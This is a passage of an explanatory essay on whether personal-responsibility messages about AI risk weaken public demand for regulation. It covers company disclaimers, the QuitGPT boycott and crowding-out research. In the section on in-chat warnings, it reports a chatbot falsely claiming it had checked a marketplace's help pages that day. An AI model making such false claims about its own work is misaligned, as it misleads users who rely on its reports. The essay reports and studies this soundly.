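# Does framing AI risk as a matter of personal responsibility weaken demands for institutional action?

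## What does it mean to say that personal responsibility crowds out institutional action?

Companies that make AI, schools that allow it and campaigners who distrust it all ask individuals to manage some of its risks, by checking a chatbot's answers, watching what their children do with it or using it less. Critics argue that people who hear that a problem is theirs to manage may press less hard for governments to regulate the companies or for courts to hold them liable. Researchers call such an effect "crowding out". They have looked for it mainly in climate and waste policy, where oil companies promoted carbon footprints and packaging companies promoted anti-litter campaigns, so applying their results to AI means arguing by analogy.

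OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns that the chatbot can sound confident while being wrong. It asks users to treat the output as a first draft and to verify quotations, data and technical information themselves. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* similarly advises users not to rely on its chatbot as their only source. By contrast, *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks to evaluate those models by standardised methods, attack them in tests to find weaknesses, and report serious incidents to regulators. *Recital 114*, in the act's preamble, adds that the evaluation should happen in particular before a model first goes on the market.

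The help pages and Article 55 cover different faults. Article 55 covers systemic risks, which are large ones, such as those to public health or security, and does not require anyone to catch a wrong date in a history essay. But the help pages and Article 55 do assign the work of finding errors to different people. The help pages are examples of personal-responsibility framing, which presents a problem as one that individuals' choices cause or can solve. Article 55 is an example of institutional action, which covers laws, regulators, taxes, liability, binding standards and public investment, as opposed to voluntary action by individuals.

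Such a notice need not be cynical. Chatbots do make mistakes, and a company that kept quiet about them would deserve more criticism. Ordinary product research can also lead a company to ask users to check for mistakes instead of saying that its product makes them. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), survey respondents disliked phrases like "AI can make mistakes" and responded well to "double-check for accuracy". A company could change its wording to suit these preferences without thinking about regulation.

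The question is timely in the United States, where Congress has yet to decide what it will require of AI companies. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. By 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious proposals on the most advanced models, none of which was law. If messages about personal conduct affect public support for regulation, they could matter while those bills are pending.

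### The i-frame and the s-frame

The best-known statement of the worry is *The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2023), by two behavioural scientists who had spent years working on the measures they now criticise. They distinguish two ways of seeing a social problem. The i-frame (for "individual") focuses on people's thoughts and behaviour, while the s-frame (for "system") focuses on the rules, norms and institutions within which people act. In their game analogy, s-frame policies change the rules, and i-frame policies help the players do better under the existing rules. For climate change, a carbon-footprint calculator belongs to the i-frame and a carbon tax to the s-frame.

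Much of their criticism concerns nudges. A nudge changes how a choice appears, for example by making one option the default, without removing any option or changing any price. Loewenstein told Bittel, in *Why Climate Change and the Obesity Epidemic Are Not Your Fault*, that the two men, who both sat on the academic advisory board of the British government's "Nudge Unit", met at one of its retreats in 2013 and discovered that they shared misgivings.

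One misgiving was that nudges achieve little. Chater and Loewenstein cite DellaVigna and Linos's analysis of 126 randomised trials, covering 23 million people, run by two large American nudge units. The average effect was 1.4%, compared with 8.7% for nudges reported in academic journals, and DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to journals publishing the successes. Even a nudge that works can change little. When Swiss suppliers made a more expensive green tariff the default, over 85% of individual customers kept it for years, but the switch at first mostly reassigned existing green power.

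Their deeper concern is that i-frame measures draw attention and support away from s-frame ones. The two complaints are logically separate, though people often make them together. A useless nudge with no effect on politics wastes a little money, while a fairly good one could still do net harm if it persuaded voters that they no longer needed a tax.

Chater and Loewenstein write that individual and systemic approaches "are not mutually exclusive". Their example is smoking, where governments combined gruesome labels on packets with taxes and bans, and they allow that health warnings may have raised public support for the bans. In their reply to commentators, they say the danger comes when someone presents the individual measure as an alternative to the systemic one. They also deny that enthusiasm for nudges is among the main causes of slow progress on climate change. This position is more modest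 than the simplified version of their argument, but some commentators, including Cass Sunstein, co-author of *Nudge*, reject even the modest version.

Which frame a measure belongs to also depends on whose behavior one considers. A ban on displaying cigarettes in shops is a nudge for smokers, who can still buy them, and a rule for shopkeepers. Similarly, a law requiring chatbot makers to display a warning about errors would be a rule for the company and a nudge for the user. Anyone asking whether individual measures displace regulation has to say how they would classify such a measure.

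### Three claims that people run together

A person who says that personal responsibility crowds out institutional action could mean any of the following:

- (a) The message changes what the individual who receives it thinks of a policy.
- (b) The message changes what the media and lawmakers attend to.
- (c) The message gives companies an argument to use in court or in lobbying.

Claim (a), about opinion, calls for an experiment in which researchers randomly assign people to see a message or not, then ask all of them about a specific law. A correlation alone could mislead. If people who always double-check chatbot answers were lukewarm about regulation, the checking might have reduced their support, or confident people might both check more and want less government. A good study would also separate policy support, meaning the backing that a person states or reveals for a measure, from policy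 demand, which is support that people act on by voting, petitioning, contacting lawmakers or protesting. Agreeing with a survey item takes little effort, and a message could lower support in a survey without reducing the number of people who write to Congress.

Testing claim (b), about attention, requires records over time of news coverage, hearings and the contents of bills, and ideally a comparable place or period without the campaign. The reasoning behind the claim is plausible enough: Chater and Loewenstein quote the economist Jason Furman, who says that policymakers have limited time and give up work on one measure whenever they take up another. But their direct evidence consists of conversations with senior officials who remembered the promise of nudges weakening support for stronger reforms, while Sunstein recalls no such case from his own time in government. Such recollections are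 a reason to check the records but can't replace them.

Evidence for claim (c), about legal and lobbying arguments, would come from documents. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, a 2026 analysis of AI providers' terms of service, quotes Anthropic's terms, which offer the service "as is" and solely at the user's own risk, and describes how Replit, a maker of coding tools, disclaims responsibility for losses that errors cause. These clauses show that companies already have the argument in writing. Showing that it works would require a judgment in which the user's failure to check reduced or defeated a company's liability, or a bill whose text changed after a company made the point to legislators.

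One of these claims can be true when another is false. A disclaimer could protect a company in court even if no customer had read it and nobody's opinion had changed. An experiment might find that a message lowers support for a law by three points in a country where the legislature would have ignored a change of that size.

Chater and Loewenstein draw on all three. They say that companies promote individual remedies in public while lobbying hard over the rules, and they treat steady corporate spending on such messages as indirect support for the idea that crowding out occurs. This spending is weak evidence for (a). It suggests that companies expected some benefit, but the benefit could have been a better public image, and companies pay for plenty of advertising that doesn't change anyone's mind.

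The evidence is also likely to be lopsided. Chater and Loewenstein observe that randomised trials favour i-frame policies, because a researcher can give different letters to different taxpayers but can rarely give half a population a different system. Research on crowding out has the same problem, since it is easy to randomise who reads a paragraph about recycling but nearly impossible to randomise which parliaments are exposed to a decade of recycling advertisements. There are therefore probably a fair number of experiments on (a), and mostly history and case law on (b) and (c). A careful null result on (a) would not rule out (b) or (c).

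### Compared with what?

Strictly, crowding out happens when attention to individual action, or taking such action, reduces support or demand for policy. If support or demand rises instead, the effect is called crowding in. There may also be no effect. Researchers on environmental behaviour treat all three outcomes as cases of "spillover", the effect of one behaviour, or of a measure aimed at it, on other behaviours and attitudes.

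The choice of comparison group can determine whether an experiment finds a rise or a fall. An imaginary experiment on a law that would require outside testing of AI models can illustrate this.

| What the group reads | Share backing the law |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| A personal message: "check your chatbot's answers" | 60% |
| A policy message: the case for the testing law | 68% |
| Both messages | 64% |

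Compared with no message, the personal message alone has no effect on support for the law, while the policy message alone raises it by eight points. A careless headline could report that eight-point gap between the two messages as damage done by the personal one, although it lowered nobody's support. Adding the personal message to the policy message halves the policy message's gain, which is crowding out in the strict sense. But a defender of the personal message could compare people who read both messages with people who read neither, and accurately report that reading about personal action left people four points more supportive of the law.

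The right comparison depends on the situation. A company adding a notice to a product whose users hear nothing about regulation should compare the personal message with no message. A campaign group with room for one leaflet should compare the two messages with each other, since printing one means giving up the chance to print the other. Where people already hear a lot about regulation, as Americans did in late 2026, comparing both messages together with the policy message alone seems closest to what critics of AI companies have in mind. An experiment with only two groups can make just one of these comparisons.

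A small experiment that finds no significant difference does not show that the message is harmless. With 500 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce the gap between 68% and 64%. A study would need roughly 2,200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual significance threshold.

### Appeals, reminders and nudges

Experiments on this subject also differ in what they present to participants, and the term "individual action" covers three quite different things.

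An appeal to virtue asks people to behave well, as BP did with its slogan "It's time to go on a low carbon diet". OpenAI makes a similar appeal about AI in *Responsible and safe use*, where it writes that achieving its mission requires "safe and thoughtful use by everyone".

Reminding people of what they have already done, without requesting anything new, may make them feel that they have done their share. Chater and Loewenstein describe an experiment of this type by Werfel, who randomly assigned Japanese households to report what they had done to save energy, then measured their support for a carbon tax. In an AI version, researchers might first ask people how often they double-checked a chatbot last month, then ask them about the testing law.

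The nudge is the most confusing of the three because studies use it in two ways. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein told participants about a possible green-energy default and then asked about a carbon tax. They presented the nudge as a policy that a government might adopt and did not ask anyone to act more responsibly. Their experiment therefore tests what happens when a cheap policy appears next to an expensive one. The results would apply fairly well to a government that offered warning labels instead of testing rules, but much less well to a help page that tells users to check their facts.

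In *Safety Nudges* (2026), researchers showed people warnings inside the chat as they used a chatbot. One participant asked about seller fees on an online marketplace, received exact rates, and asked whether they were current. The chatbot said it had checked the marketplace's help pages that day, which it had no means of doing, and a warning flagged the false claim. Such a warning is a nudge in Sunstein's broad sense. It is also a personal-responsibility message, because the participant still had to find the true fee. Its political effect could easily be the opposite of a reminder's. Someone who has just recalled a month of diligent checking may feel that users are managing the problem, but a person who sees a chatbot invent its own fact-check may want to know why the company released it in that state.

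## What are individuals being asked to do about AI risk, and by whom?

The appeal that reaches the most people is probably the notice in ChatGPT's window: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Two companies that sell AI companions, which play the part of a friend or partner, also caution their users. Character.ai reminds them that the AI is not a real person, and Replika warns them that its AI "is not equipped to give advice". *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) presents all three notices as cases of a company passing the burden of its product's faults to users.

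### Companies, governments and schools

Usage policies similarly make customers responsible for avoiding misuse. Companies list in them what customers must not do with a chatbot, and OpenAI has relied on such terms in court, in the Raine case over a teenager's suicide. ChatGPT's parental controls have no effect until a parent sets them up. A company can also do this kind of work itself, for example by predicting users' ages, which does not depend on parents. In September 2025, as the Senate held a hearing on companion chatbots and mental health, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was developing a way to do this and separate users under 18, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will tighten ChatGPT safety rules for teens* (2025).

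A few months earlier, in May 2025, Altman had told the Senate Commerce Committee that OpenAI wanted to give adults a lot of freedom with AI and "to trust them to be responsible with the tool" (quoted by Maitra and colleagues). Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports that at the same hearing Altman called proposals to make developers vet their systems before release "disastrous". When senators asked about having NIST, the federal standards agency, set AI standards, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He later supported "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Two years before the hearing, he had asked Congress for a new agency to license and audit AI models (Fortune, 2025).

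Of the company appeals, this one comes closest to offering individual responsibility as an alternative to rules, which is what worries Chater and Loewenstein. But Altman did not give his trust in users as the reason for opposing pre-release vetting. The executives at the hearing mainly cited competition with China.

They also asked the senators to put more money into training people to use AI. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to promote AI literacy in American schools. Literacy programmes are hard to classify. Public investment pays for them, which makes them institutional action, but they build individual skill, and a government could fund them alongside regulation or in place of it. A pupil who learns how chatbots fail might become a more careful user, or a better-informed critic of the companies. Activists campaigning against election spending by AI investors complain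 in their Action Network sign-up form, *No AI money in politics*, that universities tell students to "become AI-literate or stay unemployed".

### Critics who blame the users

Some opponents of AI also direct their appeals at users. They calculate how much energy it takes to say thank you to a chatbot, or treat a colleague's AI-assisted work as lazy. In late 2025, Taylor Swift's fans criticized her for allegedly using AI in a music video. The logical conclusion of such appeals is that people should stop using AI.

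People in the industry can turn the same standard against the critics. TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Cyrus Beschloss, head of a company called Verb, said of people who oppose data centres and AI that "they're using it". Greta Thunberg's opponents made the same complaint about her plastic bottles. The charge of hypocrisy only works if opposing AI is a matter of personal consumption. Someone who uses a chatbot at work can, without contradiction, want a law requiring outside tests of it, just as a driver can support speed limits.

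Maitra and colleagues think this kind of moralising is politically damaging. They argue that many of AI's harms are structural, arising from what companies build and what governments permit, yet public discussion treats them as a matter of users' conduct. Users can do little about these harms, partly because companies design the products to encourage the behaviour users are told to avoid. Policy debates can cover only so much, so talk about users' morals displaces talk about rules while the industry is pressing for fewer of them.

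Energy is one of the main examples Maitra and colleagues use. Companies have invested in ever larger models, which need more electricity and more data centres, but the statistics that circulate often cover a single query or generated video. After Altman remarked that politeness to chatbots wastes money and computing power, some people called on users to be less polite. Meanwhile, chatbots suggest follow-up questions that encourage users to carry on. Maitra and colleagues prefer the UN Environment Programme's proposals, which include measuring the harm, making companies more transparent and strengthening regulation. A per-query figure need not lead to moralising, though. A regulator would also want one, to multiply by the number of queries and estimate total energy use, and a reader who sees how small the figure is may stop feeling guilty.

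At work and in universities, critics rely on shame. Maitra and colleagues report that nearly half of American workers hide their use of AI to avoid judgement, and that most coverage of ChatGPT's early impact on higher education concerned cheating and other student misuse. They contrast this with a study in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time, and point out that companies design these assistants to sound confident. On this view, an office worker who feels ashamed of having trusted a wrong answer is blaming herself for a predictable result of how the assistant was designed. They also ask why teenagers can freely use companion chatbots if the apps are misleading enough to need warnings. When they wrote, Replika had no effective way to verify users' ages.

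These examples show that people moralise about AI use, but not that the moralising reduces support for regulation. For that claim, Maitra and colleagues rely on an analogy and on climate research.

The analogy comes from the philosopher Matej Cíbik, who argues that anti-slavery campaigners did better by calling for the abolition of slavery than for the freeing of slaves, because "abolition" directed attention to legislation and away from individual owners. This is a good reason for a campaign to name a political goal, but a weaker reason to think that personal appeals get in the way, since British abolitionists in the 1790s urged households to give up slave-grown sugar while also petitioning Parliament against the slave trade.

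According to Maitra and colleagues' summary, climate research found that individual and systemic accounts of responsibility are "often mutually exclusive due to limited attention bandwidth" in policy debates. This is a version of claim (b), about attention. Studies of discourse can show that articles about lifestyles seldom mention laws, but it is harder to show why. The lifestyle story may have taken the space, or the editor may have had no interest in regulation. The argument also depends on total attention to AI staying roughly fixed. If a story about quitting ChatGPT replaces one about football and mentions the company's lobbying, regulation gains attention. Maitra and colleagues offer no measurements of any of this for AI.

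They do not excuse individual misuse, and they think courts rightly penalised lawyers who cited cases that an AI had made up. They also say they are "not devaluing individual or collective refusal", and they mention the neo-Luddite movement with approval, so a person could accept their argument and still cancel a subscription in protest. They object to *expecting* restraint from individuals while companies and governments relax their own safety measures. The remedies they want include compensation for harm, product recalls and new legislation.

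### The QuitGPT boycott

In 2026, activists organised a boycott of ChatGPT called QuitGPT, and many people said they were taking part. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information, the organisers said a donation had prompted the boycott. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections). On its website, QuitGPT also objected to the immigration agency ICE's use of a résumé-screening tool built on an OpenAI model, and to a $50 million effort to stop states from regulating AI. Brockman himself gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes AI regulation, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026).

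A military contract then made the boycott famous. At the end of February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Pentagon demand for unrestricted access to the company's AI. Hours after the talks broke down, Altman announced that OpenAI had agreed to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified network. *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) quotes QuitGPT as saying that the deal allowed "killer robots and mass surveillance", and Altman as saying that the Pentagon had shown "a deep respect for safety".

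The organisers' participation figures rose quickly, but they measure different things. In February, TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported 17,000 pledges on the website, while Futurism reported that the campaign claimed more than 700,000 supporters. On 2 March the figure was 1.5 million people who had "taken action", which Farrant explains could mean cancelling, signing up on the website or sharing a boycott message. The figure soon reached 2.5 million. TechRounder's *QuitGPT Is Turning OpenAI Into A Trust Referendum and ChatGPT Cancellation* traced that number to a banner on the website, where the organisers described it as an estimate from signatures, social media share counts and app usage data, so someone who signed and then shared two posts could presumably be counted three times.

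Journalists sometimes reported these actions as cancellations. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* said 1.5 million people were cancelling paid subscriptions. By May, the organisers were telling Psst.org that 4.5 million people had joined "through social media and the petition", but that they had directly caused just over 200,000 subscription cancellations. Psst.org's introduction to the interview says over four million people were cancelling. Nobody has verified the 200,000 figure either. If it is right, and each of those customers paid $20 a month, OpenAI lost about $48 million a year, which is little for a company with billions in revenue. The organisers also claim to have reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, but its shares were not trading publicly, so there was no price to check.

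*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives a better idea of what happened, using app estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from the day before, compared with a usual daily change of 9%, and one-star reviews rose 775%. Daily American users fell by 13% that day and 5% the next, though some of this may be an ordinary weekend dip. The total was only 2% lower than the previous week, and on Monday daily users worldwide rose by 3%. Anthropic's Claude went to the top of Apple's American app chart, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large.

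So the reaction was sharp but small relative to ChatGPT's size, at least in its first days. People were also reacting to the Pentagon deal itself, which was widely reported, and Lee's figures can't separate those whom QuitGPT persuaded from those who would have left anyway. The organisers say that Altman later admitted to his staff that he had handled the deal badly, and they credit pressure from both the public and employees.

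At first, QuitGPT made demands of OpenAI and its executives rather than asking for regulation. The organisers said they would end the boycott when the executives stopped donating to Trump, Republicans and "their Big Tech SuperPAC". In the Psst.org interview they added that OpenAI must refuse to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI could meet all of these demands without Congress passing anything. The boycott could also move customers to other AI companies without shrinking the industry, because QuitGPT recommended Claude and Google's Gemini among the alternatives. Still, lobbying against AI laws was one of the original grievances, and in the interview the organisers promised "relentless pressure" on regulators as well as companies.

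QuitGPT's organisers have since moved further into electoral politics. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) covers a new statement they released in June, after reports that OpenAI had filed confidentially to go public. By September they were running a second campaign, *Bleeding the Future*, with a coalition of more than 50 organisations. It calls on politicians to pledge to refuse money from the super PAC Leading the Future. Senator Edward Markey, who signed the pledge, said that Congress would not find the will to pass his AI civil rights and youth privacy bills unless it rejected that money. On the Action Network form, the organisers warn supporters that if the super PAC succeeds in November's elections, "real regulation might come too late".

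The boycott did not end the organisers' interest in politics, but they were already democracy activists, so this is weak evidence about everyone else. An ordinary subscriber who cancelled in March may have gone on to write to her senator, or she may have felt that she had dealt with the matter. The participation figures don't distinguish between these outcomes.

### Resignations, walkouts and letters to Congress

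The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus testified to the Senate in 2023 and came away optimistic. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) writes that he has since "lost faith in our government", and proposes a public boycott as "a last but possibly necessary resort" until the leading companies can make their systems trustworthy. He would still prefer government action, including a deal with China. In his case, the failure of regulation led to the appeal to individuals. If such appeals are common where regulation is weak, the weak regulation may therefore have come first.

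Refusing to work for an AI company is a much bigger sacrifice than cancelling a subscription. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote publicly that neither company was "acting responsibly". A resignation deprives a company of a skilled employee, but the company can usually hire another. Coxon's public statement could do more, because it gave campaigners an insider to quote. On Irreplaceable's page *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, organisers called on people to walk out on 20 October and sign a demand to freeze AI. The page quotes Coxon alongside Anthropic and OpenAI staff who had stayed. It lists 22 partner groups, including National Nurses United and Public Citizen, and most of the walkouts listed were at universities. QuitGPT's organisers likewise told Psst.org that workers have "immense power to change policy from within".

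Other safety campaigners ask people to petition lawmakers. The campaign group Ekō asks people to sign *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026) with a name and an email address, and promises to deliver a million signatures to lawmakers, regulators and tech executives. Signers call for governments and companies to "hold powerful AI companies accountable", but do not promise to change how they use AI themselves. Resistbot's *No More Blank Checks for AI*, a letter that people can send to Congress by text message, is more specific. It names bills that would pause new data centres and ban superintelligence, and asks legislators to co-sponsor them before the session ends on 3 January. It had only 86 signers at one point after its launch in late October.

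*Do not accept* is a website that parodies company notices with mock terms of service, such as "You accept that we don't understand how they work", each followed by the line "You don't have to accept this". The campaigners then criticise the companies for breaking safety commitments and present the nuclear agreements of the Cold War as a model, rather than advising visitors to delete apps.

PauseAI and ControlAI also make policy their main request. PauseAI wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful systems, and ControlAI helps people write to their representatives. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists both organisations, alongside trade unions and faith groups. In July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* that Public First Action is spending $15 million to raise support for AI safeguards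 among Republicans and conservatives.

None of these campaigners treats better personal habits as the solution, so appeals to individual virtue alone seem to be rare in AI safety campaigning. These are prominent groups, not a random sample, and a proper estimate would require collecting many messages and coding each one by what it requests. Still, the worry seems to apply mainly to companies, schools and people who disapprove of AI use, because most messages that present a user's own care as the remedy come from them. Far fewer come from organisations that campaign on catastrophic risk.

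### Acts that replace institutions and acts that target them

Individual actions fall into two kinds, depending on whether they would still work if no company or government noticed them. Checking a chatbot's answer would still work because the user catches the error either way. A boycott over political donations needs the company to notice, since its purpose is to make the company stop donating.

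| What the individual does | Who typically asks | What is supposed to change |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the output | AI companies | The user's own results |
| Sets up parental controls | AI companies | One child's use |
| Learns how AI works | Governments, schools | The learner's skills |
| Sends fewer prompts, or abstains | Critics of AI use | The user's share of the harm |
| Cancels ChatGPT | QuitGPT | OpenAI's donations and contracts |
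| Resigns publicly | Employees, by example | The company's conduct, and public opinion |
| Signs, walks out or writes to Congress | Safety campaigners | The law |

The acts in the top four rows can replace action by a regulator or a company, but they don't have to. Plenty of people check a chatbot's answers and also want the law to make those answers better. The acts in the bottom three rows target an institution, so a person who does one has already accepted that somebody more powerful needs to change.

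The same act can belong to either category, depending on the reason for it. One person might cancel ChatGPT to shrink her carbon footprint and another because of Brockman's donations, but the two cancellations would look the same in OpenAI's records. An experiment that recorded only whether people had cancelled would mix the two together, so researchers need to record the reason as well.

Targeting a company also differs from targeting a government because it can succeed without changing the law. QuitGPT, for example, might have declared victory if OpenAI had promised in March to stop the donations. Public pressure is a form of corporate accountability, but it lasts only as long as the public keeps it up, and it binds only the company that gives in. A boycott can therefore target an institution and still take up effort that people might have put into demanding regulation. A letter asking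 a senator to co-sponsor a bill can hardly do that, since it is itself a demand for policy.

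## How could an appeal to individuals weaken or strengthen demand for regulation?

Personal appeals and personal action could plausibly change political opinion in about ten ways. Six would mostly weaken demand for regulation, and four would mostly strengthen it. Several would produce the same survey result, so the most useful predictions are those that hold for only one mechanism.

### A model of one person's decision

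A little arithmetic helps to keep the mechanisms apart. The model is only an illustration, with invented numbers that nobody has fitted to data. Suppose a person backs a rule when w × b × R exceeds c, where:

- R is the harm she thinks will remain after voluntary action.
- b is the share of that harm the rule would remove.
- w is the weight she gives to the issue.
- c is what she thinks the rule would cost, in money, convenience or freedom.

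Let w = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 40. If voluntary action has achieved nothing, R is 100 and the rule is worth 50 to her. That exceeds its cost of 40, so she supports it. If she comes to believe that careful users have already removed 40 units of harm, R falls to 60 and the rule is worth only 30. She stops supporting it, even though she still thinks it would halve the remaining harm. If someone convinces her that careful users removed only 2 units, R rises to 98, the rule is worth 49, and she supports it again.

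She changes sides when R drops to 80, so believing that users had removed 10 would not have changed her position. If the rule cost only 10, she would support it until she thought users had removed four-fifths of the harm. In this model, the rules most likely to lose support are those that people already find expensive. Climate research provides some evidence for this. *Moderating spillover* reports that reflecting on one's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy, and that one condition for a reduction was that the policy's costs fell on individuals rather than industry. A law requiring AI companies to test their models would probably seem inexpensive to most voters.

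Other mechanisms change other terms. Each row below starts from the original case of 50 against 40 and changes one number.

| What she comes to think | Mechanism | Change | Benefit against cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Careful users have mostly dealt with it" | Perceived sufficiency | R falls to 60 | 30 against 40 |
| "There's an easy fix" | False hope | R falls to 70 | 35 against 40 |
| "I have other things to worry about" | Competition for attention | w falls to 0.7 | 35 against 40 |
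| "Careless users are the real cause" | Responsibility attribution | b falls to 0.3 | 30 against 40 |
| "I've done my share" | Moral licensing | w falls to 0.6 | 30 against 40 |
| "Stop telling me what to do" | Resentment | c rises to 55 | 50 against 55 |
| "I'm someone who takes this seriously" | Consistency and identity | w rises to 1.2 | 60 against 40 |
| "I tried, and it's worse than I thought" | Learning that effort is not enough | R rises to 120 | 60 against 40 |
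| "Why should I be the only one?" | Wanting others bound | c falls to 30 | 50 against 30 |
| "Everyone seems worried about this" | Visible norms | w rises to 1.1 | 55 against 40 |

In the last four rows she already backed the rule, but the wider margin means it would take more to change her mind.

### Thinking that the problem is under control

Perceived sufficiency has three steps. First, a person does something about a problem or hears that others have. Second, she estimates how much it achieved, and the estimate is often too high. According to *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021), people who change their habits because of climate change often overestimate what small acts accomplish. Third, she concludes that government has less left to do.

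If this is the mechanism, support for regulation should fall more among people who have done more, and telling them how little their actions achieved should restore it. Werfel's *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017) found the first pattern among Japanese households. It also found signs that people considered the issue less important after reporting what they had done, which would lower w as well as R.

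The psychologist Elke Weber proposed a related idea, "single-action bias", which puts more emphasis on fear. Taking one step against a danger, she suggested, calms people, so they stop looking for further steps even if the first was a poor one. Chater and Loewenstein cite her finding that American farmers who had adapted their methods to climate change were less supportive of government climate policy. But farmers who already distrusted the government may have been quicker to adapt on their own.

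False hope arises when people hear that a painless remedy exists and, because they want to avoid a painful one, are inclined to believe the painless one will be enough. It differs from perceived sufficiency in two testable ways. It should affect even people who have taken no action themselves, and it should weaken if regulation seems less painful, since there is then less to avoid. It also differs from a general reluctance to adopt two policies at once, because a painless remedy for an unrelated problem should not reduce demand for regulation.

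Trust in any one solution, whether personal action or a law, may reduce demand for others. In *Mental models of the sixth mass extinction*, people who thought conservation policies were effective were less supportive of other kinds of policy for protecting species.

Perceived sufficiency is probably the strongest of the weakening mechanisms, since it has direct experimental support and a clear remedy. In AI, parental controls are a good place to look for it. A father who sets up ChatGPT's controls for his daughter has probably lowered the risk to her. If he then judges the whole problem by his own household, he may lose interest in a law requiring companies to verify users' ages, even though it would also protect children whose parents never set up the controls. If perceived sufficiency is the cause, telling him how many parents leave the controls off should revive his interest.

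*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a survey analysis, found that support for legal rules depended largely on whether people thought current policy was adequate. That question was about existing regulation, though, and people may not reason the same way about voluntary caution.

### Competing for attention

A personal appeal might also crowd out thoughts of regulation without changing what anyone believes. Chater and Loewenstein argue that the brain represents a thing in only one way at a time, so someone who sees a problem in terms of individuals (the i-frame) finds it hard to see it in terms of systems (the s-frame). They draw on research into ambiguous images, which people cannot see in two ways at once. But people looking at such an image usually switch back and forth within seconds. Someone who cannot think about users and companies at the same instant can likewise think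 about each in turn and support action on both.

Over longer periods, the media can change how much an issue matters to people. *Experimental Demonstrations of the “Not-So-Minimal” Consequences of Television News Programs* (Iyengar, Peters and Kinder, 1982) found that television news strongly affected which problems viewers considered important. This effect could increase demand for AI regulation. For example, ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes reminds hundreds of millions of people that the product is unreliable. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who saw AI as a high risk or knew more about it were more supportive of regulating it. The survey can't show that perceiving the risk caused the support, but it gives reason to doubt that every message about users' conduct reduces support for regulation.

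If personal appeals weaken demand for regulation by drawing attention away from it, the effect should vanish as soon as somebody mentions the policy. Ordinary surveys could therefore miss the effect, because a question about a testing law brings the law to mind. Researchers could first ask an open question, such as "What should be done about chatbot errors?", and then ask about the law directly. If the attention explanation is right, people who had read a personal appeal would be less likely than others to mention laws in their open answers, but just as likely to back the law when asked about it.

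### Who gets the blame

The political scientist Shanto Iyengar distinguished "episodic" news stories, which present a single case or event, from "thematic" ones, which present trends and general conditions. FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) illustrates the difference with two newspaper reports on American health care. One is about Reuben Robinson, whose uninsured family used emergency rooms until his wife discovered that they qualified for a state programme. The other describes a plan to repair New Hampshire's health system, where insurance coverage was declining and premiums were rising. Readers of the first story may conclude that uninsured people should look harder for help, while readers of the second are more likely to think about what the state should do.

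Iyengar (1996), in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, argued that television relies heavily on episodic stories, which lead viewers to hold private individuals responsible for national problems such as poverty and terrorism. Viewers then have more trouble connecting these problems to what political leaders did or failed to do. Geise and Maubach (2024), in *Catch me if you can*, link episodic and thematic stories to policy support through visual attention and judgements of responsibility.

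Episodic news overlaps with personal-responsibility framing, but it can also direct attention to institutions. A report on the Raine lawsuit, for example, is episodic because it covers one teenager's suicide, but it directs attention to OpenAI's conduct. A thematic article full of statistics about careless users could instead direct attention to individuals. The effect on demand for regulation depends on whom the audience holds responsible.

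In the model, blaming users lowers b, because a rule for companies will prevent less harm if careless users cause most of it. Chater and Loewenstein add that the more causal responsibility people assign to one party, the less they assign to the others.

An appeal to individuals may not always reduce support for a law. Lewry and Lombrozo (2026), reviewing research on inequality, separate four questions: who caused it, who is to blame, who could end it, and who has a duty to try. Psychologists have mostly studied the first question, but political demands mostly concern the last two. A person can blame reckless drivers for crashes and still want the government to require airbags. An experiment that measured only blame might therefore find a large shift in blame that had no political consequences.

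Blaming one party also doesn't necessarily reduce the blame on another. In one of Lewry and Lombrozo's examples, several loan officers all object to a Black applicant's loan, though one objection would have stopped it. If each acted from racism, the others' involvement hardly seems to excuse any of them. By the same reasoning, a reader could fully blame both a careless user and a careless company.

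Telling people how little individual caution achieves could show whether an appeal to individuals weakened their support for a rule because they thought users had solved the problem or because they blamed users for it. People who thought the problem was solved should return to supporting the rule, while those who blame users may decide that users ought to try harder.

Individual blame may also come more easily to people than blame of a system. Social psychologists have long argued that people overestimate the role of character in behaviour and underestimate the role of circumstances, a tendency they call the fundamental attribution error. Thomas, Kay and Laurin (2023), in *Moral psychology biases toward individual, not systemic, representations*, add three reasons specific to moral judgement:

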